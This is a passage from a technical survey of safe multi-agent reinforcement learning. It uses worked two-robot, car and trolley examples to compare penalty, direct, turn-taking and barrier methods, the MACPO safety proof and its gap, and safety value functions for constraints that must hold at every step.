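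The robots in this example don't even need randomness. The limit of 5/4 assumes that they behave the same way at every step, and independent robots fall short because the model gives them nothing in common to act on. With a shared clock, they could meet at B on the fourth step and at A on every other step. The fourth step has weight 1/8, so B's score would equal its floor, A's score would be 15/8 and the reward would be 2.

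*Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same problem for a single agent that has to cover two areas. If one area has a higher penalty weight, the agent visits only that one. If the weights are equal, a policy that visits both areas may be optimal, but so may one that ignores an area. A zero duality gap therefore doesn't ensure that the penalty method returns a safe policy. The proposed remedy is to make the current weights an input to every agent's policy. For the two robots, this would make alternating between the sites a solution, because going to A, B, A, B and so on earns 2 and gives the sites scores of 4/3 and 2/3. Both robots would need the same copy of the weights, because they would never meet if one copy lagged by a step.

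Other designers accept the duality gap. In *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, Kahe and Kebriaei (2024) acknowledge that the gap may not be zero but still solve the dual problem, because Lagrange multipliers suit agents that learn without a central coordinator. Each agent keeps its own estimate of every multiplier. They prove that these estimates converge to the same values across agents and that the algorithm converges to an equilibrium point, and they analyse how far that point may be from the best policy.

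### A direct method, and a case where it does worse

Chen and colleagues also propose a method without Lagrange multipliers. In each round, it checks whether any safety score is below its minimum by more than a set tolerance. If so, every agent adjusts its policy to raise that score. Otherwise, they all adjust their policies to raise the reward.

On the two-robot problem, this method has been proved to approach the best product policy, (1/4, 1/4), when p and q start within a factor of 1.5 of each other and their product starts between 0.06 and 0.135. With a step size of 0.001, p and q eventually stay within 0.014 of 1/4, and the policy stays safe. In simulations from five such starts, including (0.45, 0.3), the policies were safe after about 2,500 rounds and the reward settled close to 5/4.

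All of these starts lean towards site B. From (0.8, 0.2), however, the first robot would shift towards B and the second towards A, by equal amounts, until both reached the centre. The slopes are zero there, so the method would stop with a reward of 1.

Chen and colleagues constructed a second example that reverses the ranking of the two methods. In the robot version, only inspections at A now earn a reward, so the expected total is 2pq. The single safety score counts meetings at either site and must be at least 1.8 out of 2. The best policy is to meet at A every time, and the penalty method finds it in the first round because it is already the best policy with a penalty weight of zero. The direct method fails from every start with p + q = 1 because the robots' adjustments cancel. The sum p + q stays at 1, so the safety score, 4p(1−p), never exceeds 1.

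The penalty method's failure is more serious than the direct method's. The bad starts for the direct method all lie on one line, and a small random disturbance would normally push the robots off it. The penalty method's failure in the first example does not depend on an unlucky start, and no setting of the penalty weights would have produced a safe policy.

### Large teams, partial views and conflicting rewards

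If n agents have C actions each, they have Cⁿ joint actions. Two robots with two actions each have only four, but ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 in every state. A linear programme for a central controller must assign a frequency to each one, and value iteration must compare them all unless the problem's structure allows a shortcut. So even the "easy" problems are easy only relative to the number of joint actions, which grows exponentially with the number of agents.

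With ten agents and five actions each, a method that updates the agents in turn considers 50 actions rather than every combination. This saving is a large part of the appeal of equilibria, which are policies that no agent can improve alone. The best safe policy is an equilibrium, but Alatur and colleagues consider it intractable to compute for large teams, so they search for any equilibrium. Jordan and colleagues do the same without the central coordination that taking turns requires.

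Partial views make it much harder to find an optimal joint policy, even without safety constraints. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) considers teams that act for a fixed number of steps while each agent sees only its own observations. It proves that, for two or more agents, deciding whether some joint policy reaches a given expected reward is *NEXP-complete*. This means that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every such problem, a conclusion that depends on no unproved assumption. The worst cases probably take doubly exponential time. The problem is still NEXP-complete for three or more agents when their combined observations always reveal the full state.

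The hardness proof turns a puzzle, filling a huge square grid with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match, into a team problem. The environment picks two positions at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its position without knowing the other's. The team loses a point if the two positions are the same but the tiles differ, if the positions are neighbours and the tiles don't match, or if the top left corner gets the wrong tile. The agents can be sure of losing nothing only if they follow the same complete and correct tiling, so finding a perfect joint policy means solving the puzzle. A single agent with a partial view faces a PSPACE-complete problem, which algorithms can solve in exponential time. Adding safety limits can't make the general team problem easier, because it still includes cases where no policy could exceed the limits, and those cases are as hard as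 the problem without limits.

Equilibria can also be hard to find. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) cites the result that computing a Nash equilibrium is *PPAD-complete* for one-step games with two or more players. Such problems always have a solution, but researchers widely believe that no fast algorithm can find it in general. If that belief is right, Foster and colleagues prove, no polynomial-time algorithm for games with several steps can always produce a sequence of independent policies that leaves each player with little regret, meaning that no fixed alternative would have given that player a much better result. This holds for two players whose policies depend only on the current state and the time step, even if one computer controls both.

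These results cover games in which players can have different rewards. Without constraints, a team with one reward and full information can look for the best joint action, which is always an equilibrium. An equilibrium is therefore easier to find than the optimum only in favourable settings such as teams and potential games.

| Problem | Safety limits | What the agents see | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
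| Best policy for one agent | on average | the full state | polynomial, by linear programme |
| Best policy for a team | none | the full state | polynomial in the number of joint actions |
| Best product policy for a team | on average | the full state | no known polynomial-time algorithm |
| Best policy for a team over a fixed number of steps | none | only their own observations | NEXP-complete |
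| Nash equilibrium in a one-step game with different rewards | none | the whole game | PPAD-complete |

### What the weaker target gives up

The best argument for settling for a local optimum is that a designer can check the result. The designer can find out whether a pair (p, q) is safe by calculating two scores, without knowing the best policy. Once one robot's policy is fixed, the designer can use a linear programme to check whether the other robot can improve alone, because this is a single-agent problem. But to confirm that a policy is the best, the designer has to rule out every other safe policy.

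Neither check limits how much reward the robots lose. At the tips of the lens, they earn only a fifth of the best product policy's reward.

Chen and colleagues give a far worse case in their second example. Its safe policies form two separate regions, one near (1, 1) and one near (0, 0). In the second region, the robots meet nearly every time, but at the site that earns nothing. Their best policy there is p = q ≈ 0.053, with a safety score of exactly 1.8 and a reward of about 0.0056. A robot that went to A more often would break the safety limit, and so would any small joint change that raised the reward. This policy passes even the strictest local test, the one for a joint local optimum, yet it earns less than 0.3% of the maximum. To do better, both robots would have to switch sites at the same time. This example has no duality gap, so a zero gap does not rule out bad local optima.

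A designer can put a limit on how much reward might be missing by solving the priced problem, which gives an upper bound on the best safe reward even when its solution is unsafe. For the original robots the bound is 2, so (1/4, 1/4) earns at least 62.5% of the best safe reward, while a tip is guaranteed only 12.5%. These guarantees may be too pessimistic, as they are here, because independent robots cannot reach 2. The bound also requires an optimal solution to the priced team problem, which is infeasible to find for many large teams and for most teams with partial views.

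A designer may not want the optimum, because it can leave no safety margin if the model is slightly wrong. At (1/4, 1/4), A's score is exactly at its floor.

### When a team can do better

The simplest way to do better is to give the agents a shared signal. Robots could easily carry the same list of random numbers, or synchronised clocks. A team that can correlate its choices freely has no duality gap, and its best policy comes from the controller's linear programme. The remaining difficulty is the size of that programme. Shared randomness also helps when rewards differ. Foster and colleagues describe earlier algorithms that use it to efficiently compute a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a joint policy in which no player would gain by switching to a policy chosen in advance.

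A second favourable case is a problem that separates into one part per agent. Suppose ten buildings each choose among five power settings, the reward is the sum of their comfort levels, and the sum of their average power use is limited. If the model has a single state, both sums depend only on how often each building uses each setting. Correlating the choices makes no difference, so there is no gap, and a linear programme with 50 frequencies finds the best policy. Collisions don't separate, because the harm depends on what two agents do together.

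Chen and colleagues measure how far a problem is from this ideal by its *advantage gap*, the largest difference between the benefit of a joint action and the sum of the benefits of each agent's part in it. When the gaps for the reward and the safety scores are all zero, their direct method converges to the best product policy. Otherwise the guarantee includes an error of the order of the gap divided by (1−γ)². The robots' reward has an advantage gap of 2, which makes this error term 8. No policy earns more than 2, so the general guarantee is useless here, and only the separate proof for this example shows the method works.

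For some tasks, a fraction of the optimal reward can be guaranteed because the reward is *submodular*. This means it has diminishing returns, so an extra agent adds less when the team already covers more. Cameras that watch a field are the standard example, because their views overlap. The task with two inspecting robots is the opposite, because a site gives no reward until the second robot arrives.

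For a submodular reward that never falls when an agent joins, a greedy method places the agents one at a time, each where it adds the most. With N agents, every placement closes at least 1/N of the remaining distance to the best total. After N placements, at most (1 − 1/N)ᴺ of the initial distance is left, which is less than 1/e, so the greedy method reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the optimum. Guaranteeing more is NP-hard in general.

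In coverage tasks with diminishing returns, a local optimum achieves at least half of the global optimum. Suppose no camera can increase the total coverage by moving alone. Then a camera that moved to its place in the best arrangement would add no more to the others' coverage than it adds now. Because returns diminish, the cameras' present contributions sum to no more than the present total, so the best arrangement can cover at most twice as much. The argument still holds if each camera has its own set of permitted places, but it fails if one camera's permitted places depend on where the others are.

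Prajapat, Turchetta and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Multi-Agent Learning for Safe Coverage Control*, combine the greedy guarantee with safety. In one of their simulations, three drones monitor gorilla nests in a sanctuary in Cameroon while avoiding bad weather. The drones don't know in advance where the nests are or which places are safe, except for the places where they start. They take measurements and move only to places that the measurements show to be safe with high confidence. The paper proves that, with high probability, its algorithm, SafeMaC, sends drones only to safe places and achieves final coverage of at least 1 − 1/e of the best that the drones could safely reach, minus a chosen tolerance. This benchmark excludes places that are only barely safe. The theorem also assumes that safety and nest density vary smoothly from place to place.

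The experiments also show that caution alone can reduce coverage. A simpler algorithm that used only places already shown to be safe, without exploring to find others, finished quickly but got stuck in a local optimum with much lower coverage than SafeMaC. Another algorithm explored the entire safe area before placing the drones. SafeMaC matched its coverage with as few as half the measurements.

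In this model, the safety of a place doesn't depend on which other drones are nearby. No rule requires two drones to keep apart, so the model lacks the kind of shared limit that causes the robots' problem. The greedy theory does allow some limits on the whole team. According to *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026), most work on multi-agent coverage limits how many places the team may choose or uses *matroid constraints*, such as a rule of one place per agent. Both kinds of limit differ from a cap on expected harm. The survey notes that when agents have different abilities, the right guarantee also depends on the mix of abilities in the team, and it lists sharper bounds for such teams as an open question.

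*Submodular Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Effective Online Distributed Task Allocation* (2026) extends these ideas to agents that learn. Each agent's reward is its marginal contribution, the team's coverage minus what the others would cover without it. What the others would cover doesn't depend on the agent's own action, so any action that raises its contribution raises the team's coverage by the same amount. In simulated coverage tasks, agents learned better from this reward than from a shared reward for the team's progress.

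*Submodular Policy Learning for Distributed Task Allocation in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an approximation guarantee for an entire run of fixed length. Its main condition is that the total reward has diminishing returns in the set of actions taken, with each action labelled by agent and time. Watching a fixed set of targets, for example, meets this condition if the area an agent covers with a given action does not depend on the current state.

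## How can agents improve step by step and stay within the limits?

A team that learns on real machines incurs the costs of every policy it tries during training. A learning algorithm for average-cost constraints should therefore keep the expected costs within their limits throughout training while it raises the reward. This is harder for a team than for a single agent because each agent chooses its next change based on the others' current policies, which are about to change too.

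### Two safe changes can add up to an unsafe one

Suppose the two robots start at (0.3, 0.3), where site A's score is 0.18 and its floor is 0.125. Either robot can safely cut its probability of going to A to 0.208 if the other stays at 0.3. If both do so at once, A's score falls to 0.087, below the floor, because both have used the same slack of 0.055. The reward rises to 1.34, more than any safe product policy can earn. A designer who watched only the reward would therefore see this as progress.

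Simultaneous changes can also go wrong without breaking a limit. From (0.8, 0.2), the first robot's best safe reply to the second is 0.3125, and the second's best safe reply to the first is 0.6875. Either change alone would raise the reward from 0.64 to 1.225, but both together take the robots to (0.3125, 0.6875), where the reward is only 0.86. The best replies from there lead back to (0.8, 0.2), so the robots alternate between these two points forever. *TRIDENT* (2026), a recent method for safe multi-agent learning, updates its agents one after another because, when all of them change at once, each update invalidates the calculations behind the others.

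### Updates in turn

The best-known algorithm of this kind is Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO), which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2021. It builds on the *advantage* of a joint action, which is how much better the action is than the team's average behaviour in the same state. For any ordering of the agents, this advantage is exactly the sum of one share per agent. Each agent's share is the gain from its action, given the actions of the agents before it and the usual policies of those after it.

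For example, robots at (0.3, 0.3) meet with probability 0.58. If both go to A, they are certain to meet, so the advantage is 0.42. The first robot's share is −0.28, because going to A while the second follows its usual policy lowers the chance of a meeting to 0.3. The second robot's share is +0.70, because the chance rises from 0.3 to 1 when it goes to A too.

In each round, MACPO in its theoretical form does the following:

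1. It computes the advantages for the reward and for every cost under the current joint policy.
2. It puts the agents in a random order.
3. Each agent in turn chooses a new policy, taking into account the new policies of the agents before it. It maximises its expected share of the advantage, minus a penalty for changing its policy.
4. Each agent may choose only policies that keep an upper estimate of its own costs within their limits, and that lie close enough to its old policy to protect the other agents' limits.

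The penalty is necessary because the advantages describe the old policy. They remain accurate only while the team visits roughly the same states as before. MACPO measures a change of policy by its *KL divergence*, which for one state is

D = Σ π_old(a) ln( π_old(a) / π_new(a) )

This is zero if nothing changes, and for small changes it grows with the square of the change in probability. The algorithm uses the largest value over all states, and multiplies it by a penalty factor

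ν = 4γA / (1 − γ)²

where A is the largest advantage in absolute value. If Lₕ is the expected share of agent h and Dₕ its change of policy, the new reward satisfies

J(new) ≥ J(old) + Σ (Lₕ − νDₕ)

An agent that keeps its old policy contributes zero to the sum. Since each agent maximises its own term, no term is negative and the reward cannot fall.

The safety argument uses a similar bound for each cost of each agent i:

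Jᵢ(new) ≤ Jᵢ(old) + Lᵢ + νᵢ Σ Dₕ

Here Lᵢ is the change in cost predicted from the old advantages for agent i's new policy, νᵢ is the penalty factor for that cost, and the last sum covers all the agents. The gap between an agent's current cost and its limit therefore restricts how much all the agents together can change their policies. Gu and colleagues derive their main theorem from these two bounds, proving that the reward never falls and every limit holds in every round.

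With a discount factor of 0.99 and a largest advantage of 1, the penalty factor is 4 × 0.99 / 0.01² = 39,600. One unit of slack then allows a total change of only about 0.000025 in KL divergence, if the predicted cost stays the same. An agent that used this whole budget could move a probability from 0.5 to about 0.5036. Ten agents with equal shares could each move one from 0.5 to about 0.5011.

*Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation* (2025), which studies teams without safety costs, argues that giving every agent the same small limit on policy change slows learning and can trap the team near a poor local optimum when one agent has to change more than the rest. It instead sets a single limit for the whole team and divides it unevenly among the agents.

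### A gap in the safety proof

The theorem assumes that the initial policy stays within the limits. The pseudocode also allows an initial policy that breaks a limit, but then the next agent may have no permitted policy to choose.

The cost bound has a more serious problem. In this model, each agent's cost depends directly on the state and that agent's own action, and the bound predicts the change in that cost from the agent's new policy alone. But other agents also affect the cost by changing the state, as the driver who runs a red light does.

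Suppose one car is stuck in a queue and incurs a cost of 1 for every step in a traffic jam, whatever it does. A second car causes a jam at the next step whenever it runs the light. With a discount factor of 1/2, the first car's expected cost equals the probability x that the second car runs the light, because x(1/2 + 1/4 + …) = x. If the second car starts to run the light half the time instead of a tenth of the time, the first car's cost rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The bound wrongly rules out any rise, because all of the first car's actions are equally costly, which makes their advantages, the predicted change Lᵢ and the penalty factor all zero.

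The proof borrows a single-agent inequality. For a team, this inequality requires the advantage of the whole joint action, but the proof uses the advantage of one agent's action, averaged over the *old* policies of the others. The theorem itself fails in a variant where the first car's choices slightly affect its own cost. In that variant, the algorithm lets the second car run the light a little more often each round, until the first car's cost exceeds its limit.

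The remedy is to split the joint action's cost advantage among the agents in order, as is done for the reward. Each agent then has to count its effect on everyone's costs. Zheng and colleagues describe MACPO in this corrected form, for teams that share one cost. The budget is calculated the same way, except that A becomes the largest cost advantage of any joint action.

The theorem also doesn't establish where the process ends. The reward never falls, but it may stop rising. Under the original rules, an agent cannot move at all while another agent that has yet to take its turn is exactly at its limit. If two agents are exactly at their limits, no agent can move first, so the whole team freezes. Some agent might still have a safe way to improve, because the rules use a cautious bound rather than the true costs. Gu and colleagues do not prove that their algorithm reaches an equilibrium.

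### From the theorem to a working program

The program that people run replaces the quantities in the theorem with ones it can compute:

| In the theorem | In the program |
|---|---|
| The largest KL divergence over all states | The average over sampled states |
| The full effect of a new policy on reward and cost | A straight-line approximation around the old policy |
| Exact advantages | Estimates that neural networks learn from sampled runs |
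| A choice among policies known to be safe | A search for a step that looks safe on the samples, and a recovery step if it finds none |

Limiting the average KL divergence across states is a much weaker constraint than limiting the maximum. Suppose the team spends one step in a thousand in a state where two cars are about to collide. A KL divergence of 6.5 between the old and new policies in that state adds only 0.0065 to the average, the threshold Gu and colleagues used for their simulated walking robots. That change could cut a driver's probability of braking from one half to less than one in a million.

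The threshold is also much looser than the theory allows. The threshold is about 260 times the change that one unit of slack permits, given the same discount factor of 0.99 and a largest cost advantage of 1. Some of the cost limits in the experiments were as low as 0.2.

The recovery step ignores the reward and moves the policy in the direction that lowers the estimated cost fastest. In Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2023), *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, the criticism is that MACPO's approximations often make updates infeasible, and that recovering from them wastes samples. Their alternative first finds the ideal new policy without regard to the neural network that has to represent it. This policy multiplies each action's old probability by

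exp( (reward advantage − w × cost advantage) / λ )

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The weight w rises when the cost exceeds its limit and falls when there is slack, and λ controls how far the policy moves. The program then trains the network to come as close as possible to this ideal. The method is simpler than MACPO and did better in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, but the bound on its violations is only approximate. In practice the program keeps λ fixed and sets a term that is hard to estimate to zero.

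Gu and colleagues offer their own simpler variant, MAPPO-Lagrangian, which turns the limits into penalties and adjusts the penalty weights during training. To keep changes small, it gives an agent no further credit for moving an action's probability more than 20% away from its old value. In their experiments, MAPPO-Lagrangian took five gradient steps per update, which can be too few to satisfy the limits early in training.

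### Robots divided among several agents

To test both programs, Gu and colleagues adapted two sets of robot simulations in which different agents control different parts of the same body. One agent might move two legs of a four-legged "ant" while another moves the other two. The ant walks along a corridor, and each step counts as 1 toward the safety limit if the ant comes within 1.8 metres of a wall or falls over. A running "half-cheetah" must keep away from moving bombs. In a third task, robot arms insert a peg into a hole without touching the areas around it, and in one version each of fourteen joints has its own agent.

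The results cover five random seeds. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian both started from unsafe policies and quickly brought their costs to zero or close to it. IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO, which have no constraints, largely violated the limits. MACPO lowered the cost more steadily, while MAPPO-Lagrangian usually achieved a higher reward and even beat MAPPO on the ant tasks. Neither ever achieved a higher reward than HAPPO, which also updates its agents in turn but without constraints, so the constraints seem to have reduced the reward. The comparison does not show how much of that reduction was unavoidable, because nobody knows the best safe policy for these tasks.

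The programs did well, but these results don't test the theorem. The starts were unsafe, and the cost at each step depends on where the robot's body ends up, which all the agents determine together. Zheng and colleagues also point out that sampling errors, local approximations and a limited search for each step leave individual runs without a guarantee.

### Taking turns until nobody can gain

For constrained potential games, Alatur and colleagues prove that their algorithm reaches an approximate equilibrium. It also updates one agent at a time, but that agent can change its policy by any amount that keeps it within the limits, because the other agents' policies stay fixed during the update.

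The agents start from a feasible policy. In each round, every agent solves a single-agent problem to find a policy within ε/2 of its best safe reply to the others. Only the agent with the largest gain switches to its new policy. The algorithm stops when no gain exceeds ε/2. At that point, no agent can gain more than ε by switching to another safe policy while the others keep theirs.

The procedure must stop because each switch raises the potential function by more than ε/2, and the potential can rise only so far. With n agents, H steps per run and rewards between 0 and 1, it can rise by at most nH in total, so there are at most 2nH/ε rounds. For two agents with six steps and ε = 0.1, that is at most 240 rounds.

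The two robots need only one switch. From (0.3, 0.3), one of them moves to 0.208, A's score reaches its floor, and neither can gain any more. The reward is 1.233, slightly below the best product policy's 1.25. From (0.8, 0.2), taking turns gives a reward of 1.225, while Chen and colleagues' direct method ends at the centre with a reward of 1. But the algorithm never leaves an equilibrium it starts from, so its reward stays at 1 if it starts at the centre and at 1/4 if it starts at a tip of the lens.

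Every policy along the way has to be safe. Alatur and colleagues warn that if small violations are allowed, the algorithm can get stuck at an unsafe policy that is not an equilibrium. The robots can get stuck this way at (0.94, 0.06), just outside a tip of the lens, where both scores are 0.113. Site A needs more visits from the second robot, and site B needs more from the first. Neither robot can repair both scores alone, so an algorithm that moves one robot at a time can never return to safety.

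A safe starting policy can be hard to find. With a single shared cost, the agents can look for the policy that minimizes it, which is a team problem without constraints. Having several limits makes the search harder. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2025) cites a proof that finding a feasible point is NP-hard in general, even when each player faces a simple problem once the others have chosen.

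If the agents don't know the transition probabilities, they have to estimate them from samples. The analysis then requires that every agent can keep the cost below its limit by some margin ζ, whatever the others do. The robots don't meet this condition, because if the second always goes to A, site B's score is zero whatever the first does. Where the condition holds, the number of samples grows roughly as H⁸/(ε³ζ²) if the agents can sample any state and action, as in a simulator. If they can learn only by acting, and must stay safe while learning, the bound is about H¹⁰/ε⁵ divided by the square of a margin that must be available at every turn. Doubling the length of a run multiplies the first bound by 256 and the second by 1,024.

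In a test with a known model, two agents crossed a four-by-four grid in six steps to reach a target worth 10 points to each. Each collision had a cost of 1, and the expected cost had to stay below 0.1. Over 20 runs, the agents started with no collisions and ended with an average cost close to the limit, as expected of agents that maximise reward within a constraint. The penalty method could return a policy under which the agents always collided.

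### Moving together in small steps

Jordan and colleagues' method does not require agents to take turns in potential games where all agents share one cost. Each agent sees the state, the cost, and its own actions and rewards, but not the other agents' actions or policies.

Their method replaces the original problem with a series of easier ones. If π′ is the current joint policy, the next one should maximise

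Φ(π) − ‖π − π′‖² / 2η

subject to

C(π) + ‖π − π′‖² / 2η + β ≤ d

where Φ is the potential function, C the expected cost, d its limit, η a step size and β a small extra margin. The squared distance makes large joint moves unattractive and also counts them as a cost. When η is small enough, it outweighs the curvature that makes the original problem hard, and each of the easier problems has a single best solution. To approach that solution, all the agents adjust their policies at the same time. While the estimated cost is low enough they follow the slope of their rewards, and otherwise they all move to lower the cost.

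Jordan and colleagues prove that, with exact slopes, at least one policy in the series is an ε-approximate equilibrium after a number of steps that grows as 1/ε⁴. With sampled runs, the number of samples grows as 1/ε⁷ and the result holds on average. The agents must start strictly inside the limit, and an easier problem with some margin must be available at every stage. All agents must also run the same algorithm and make the same random choice of which intermediate policy to keep, which Jordan and colleagues acknowledge is an implicit form of coordination. The policies they try between stages can exceed the limit, because the rule lowers the cost only after an estimate is too high.

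A later method by Jordan and Kamgarpour keeps every policy inside the limits while all the players move at once. It covers games with no changing state, such as the robots' problem, and adds a *log barrier* to each player's objective. For the robots, the objective becomes

R + μ ln(S_A − 1/8) + μ ln(S_B − 1/8)

where R is the reward, S_A and S_B are the two scores, and μ is a small weight. The logarithm falls without limit as a score approaches its floor, so both robots turn back before they reach it. The algorithm also shortens their steps near the floors so that they can't jump across. With μ = 0.01, robots that start at (0.3, 0.3) and take equal steps settle near (0.255, 0.255), where A's score is 0.130 and the reward is 1.24. This is slightly better than the result of taking turns from the same start, and it leaves a small safety margin.

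The methods differ widely in how much more work they need for a more exact equilibrium:

| Method | What the bound counts | Growth | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns, known model | rounds | 1/ε | × 2 |
| Taking turns, with a simulator | samples | 1/ε³ | × 8 |
| Taking turns, learning safely by acting | samples | 1/ε⁵ | × 32 |
| Moving together, exact slopes | steps | 1/ε⁴ | × 16 |
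| Moving together, sampled runs | samples | 1/ε⁷ | × 128 |
| Log barrier, no changing state, exact slopes | steps | 1/ε³ | × 8 |

The rows are not directly comparable, because each round of taking turns includes solving a complete single-agent problem for every agent, but they suggest that improving without a coordinator takes much longer. Jordan and colleagues leave open whether their bound of 1/ε⁷ can be reduced to match the 1/ε⁵ for taking turns.

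All of these results guarantee only an equilibrium. The proof for agents moving together gives slightly more, because one of its steps shows that they reach an approximate KKT point of the team's problem. Jordan and colleagues expect that extending the method to two costs would need only minor changes. The extended method should not stop at the tips of the lens, which are equilibria but not KKT points, but it could still stop at the centre.

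### Penalty methods and larger teams

Penalty methods are simpler but have weaker guarantees. Chen and colleagues point out that the earlier proofs of convergence to stationary points do not bound how far the resulting policy exceeds its limits or falls short of the best reward. Their own analysis does bound the violation, but the bound includes a term of twice the duality gap, which more training does not reduce. *TRIDENT* raises the practical objection that the agents carry out unsafe actions in the environment while the penalty weights swing back and forth.

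*TRIDENT* itself returns to updating agents in turn, with each update limited to a small change in policy. It estimates safety with learned functions modelled on Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system stays stable. Like MACPO, it needs a recovery step for cases where no nearby policy appears to satisfy all the limits. This can happen only when the current policy's estimated costs are already too high, because otherwise the agents could keep that policy.

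Du, Gou and Cai (2025), in *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System*, note that MACPO's guarantee assumes the value functions are known and that the method ignores limits on what each agent can observe. In their system, each agent passes messages to its neighbours through a *graph neural network*, a network whose connections follow who can see or talk to whom. The size of the program does not depend on the number of agents, so a policy trained with a small team can control a larger one without further training.

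Du and colleagues also extend the recovery step to several limits. The step lowers a weighted sum of the costs that exceed their limits, giving more weight to larger violations. If one cost exceeds its limit by 2 and another by 1, the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. In simulations, the method balanced reward and safety better than its rivals, and the researchers also ran it on wheeled vehicles. The proof covers updates to a team during training, so the evidence that a policy stays safe in a larger team comes from experiments. The limits apply to expected total costs, and Li and Azizan object that such constraints do not ensure safety at all times.

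## What can be promised when safety must hold at every step?

If even one crash is unacceptable, a designer needs to constrain cost at every step, not just on average. In theory, limiting average cost to zero achieves this, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is always zero. But algorithms designed for average limits work badly when the limit is zero. MACPO, for example, restricts each policy change according to how far the average cost is below the limit, and the cost can't fall below zero. Safety at every step also requires planning ahead, because a team in a safe state may already be unable to avoid an unsafe one.

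### Safe now, doomed later

Suppose a car is heading for a wall. At each step the driver can change the speed by at most one metre per step, and the car then moves at the new speed. From a speed of 4, the car needs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 metres to stop under full braking. In general, a car with speed v needs v(v − 1)/2 metres. If the wall is only 5 metres away when the speed is 4, the car hasn't hit it yet but can no longer avoid it.

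The states with enough room to stop form a *controlled invariant set*, a set of safe states that some joint policy can keep the system within forever. From any state outside the largest such set, the agents will eventually violate the constraint whatever they do. Li and Azizan point out that maximising reward from such a state is ill-posed and can make training unstable.

To find these sets, they use a *safety value function*, an idea from control theory. Let m(x) be the margin by which state x satisfies the safety condition, with negative values for a violation. (This is −h in the notation used earlier for every-step constraints.) If a joint policy takes the system from x₀ = x through the states x₁, x₂ and so on, the safety value of x under that policy is

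V(x) = the lowest value of ρᵗ⁺¹ m(xₜ) over all steps t = 0, 1, 2, …

where ρ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If m is the distance to the wall and ρ = 0.9, the doomed car has a safety value of 0.9⁴ × (−1), or about −0.66, under full braking. With 6 metres to go, the car stops just in time and its safety value is 0. Every state from which the policy stays safe for ever has the value 0, because the margins never become negative and their weights shrink towards zero. (Strictly, 0 may be a limit that the sequence only approaches.) All other states have negative values. The safety value therefore separates the states that a given policy can keep safe from those that it can't.

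The value of a state also follows from the value of the next state x′:

V(x) = ρ × min{ m(x), V(x′) }

An algorithm can start with any guess for V and apply this equation repeatedly. Each pass shrinks the largest error by at least the factor ρ.

### Finding a safe region one agent at a time

In Li and Azizan's method, every agent has a *safety policy*, which ignores the reward and only tries to keep the team safe. The algorithm repeats three steps:

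1. It computes V for the current joint safety policy.
2. It puts the agents in a random order.
3. In every state, each agent in turn chooses the action that leads to the highest safety value, given the new choices of the agents before it and the old choices of those after it. It keeps its old action unless another one is better.

The safety value never falls, because each agent can keep its old action. Following the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards is therefore at least as safe as following the old policy throughout. The same argument applies at every later step, so always following the new policy is also at least as safe. If there are finitely many states and actions, the improvements must eventually stop. No agent can then raise the safety value of any state by changing only its own policy, so the safety policies are a Nash equilibrium of a game in which safety is the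 only goal.

Unlike most of the methods for average limits, this search doesn't need to start from a safe policy. It can start with a policy that crashes from every state and enlarge the safe region as it runs.

### Earning reward inside the region

Each agent also has a *task policy*, which earns the reward. Inside the region the safety policies have identified, the algorithm permits a joint action only if the next state has a safety value of at least zero. After any permitted action, the team could therefore switch to its safety policies and stay safe forever.

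By induction, a team that starts in the region never leaves it. If the state at step t is in the region, the team takes a permitted action, so the state at step t + 1 has a safety value of at least zero and is also in the region. Since every state in the region satisfies the safety condition, the team never violates it.

The agents improve their task policies in turn. Each chooses the action with the highest expected reward among those permitted given the other agents' current actions. One agent's choice can reduce the next agent's options but never eliminate them all, because the joint action is already permitted before the next agent's turn and that agent can always repeat its own part of it. This still holds when the safety policies change, because safety values never fall and permitted actions stay permitted. When a state joins the region, the agents first set their task policies there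 to match their safety policies, which gives them a permitted joint action to start from.

Li and Azizan prove that the task policies converge to a generalised Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can raise the reward by changing only its own policy while keeping the team's actions permitted. Outside the region, the agents follow their safety policies.

### A safe region that is only locally optimal

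The equilibrium may fall short of the best safe policy in two ways. As with average limits, agents that improve one at a time can miss a better joint policy. Here they can also underestimate the set of safe states, because they found it by improving one at a time.

The floors in the two-robot example apply to averages, so an every-step version needs a different task. Suppose site A is on level ground and site B is at the foot of a ramp. The robots now carry their lamp and camera on one trolley. At A, either robot can push the trolley onto the ramp, where each robot then either brakes or lets go:

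| On the ramp | What happens | Margin there | Safety value of the ramp (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both brake | the trolley stops at B | 1 | 0 |
| Neither brakes | it hits the wall below | −1 | −0.81 |
| Only one brakes | it swings round and tips over | −2 | −1.62 |

Suppose the safety policies start with both robots letting go on the ramp and holding the trolley still at A. If only one robot switched to braking, the ramp's safety value would fall from −0.81 to −1.62, so neither robot switches. The search stops there and leaves the ramp out of the safe region, even though the ramp is safe when both robots brake.

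Suppose instead that the first robot starts out braking and the second doesn't. If the second robot updates first, it brakes too and the ramp becomes safe. If the first robot updates first, it stops braking, because crashing (−0.81) is better than tipping over (−1.62). Whether the ramp counts as safe therefore depends on the random order in which the agents update. Li and Azizan acknowledge that the region depends on the initial policy and the update order, and they call any region found this way "a maximal identifiable" controlled invariant set. This set contains the safe region of every earlier safety policy in the search, but it can be smaller than the largest region a better-coordinated team could keep safe.

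The algorithm can't distinguish the wrongly excluded states from those that no policy could keep safe. If the trolley had no brakes, the ramp would have the same safety value of −0.81. Li and Azizan therefore treat all excluded states as unsafe and try only to raise their safety values.

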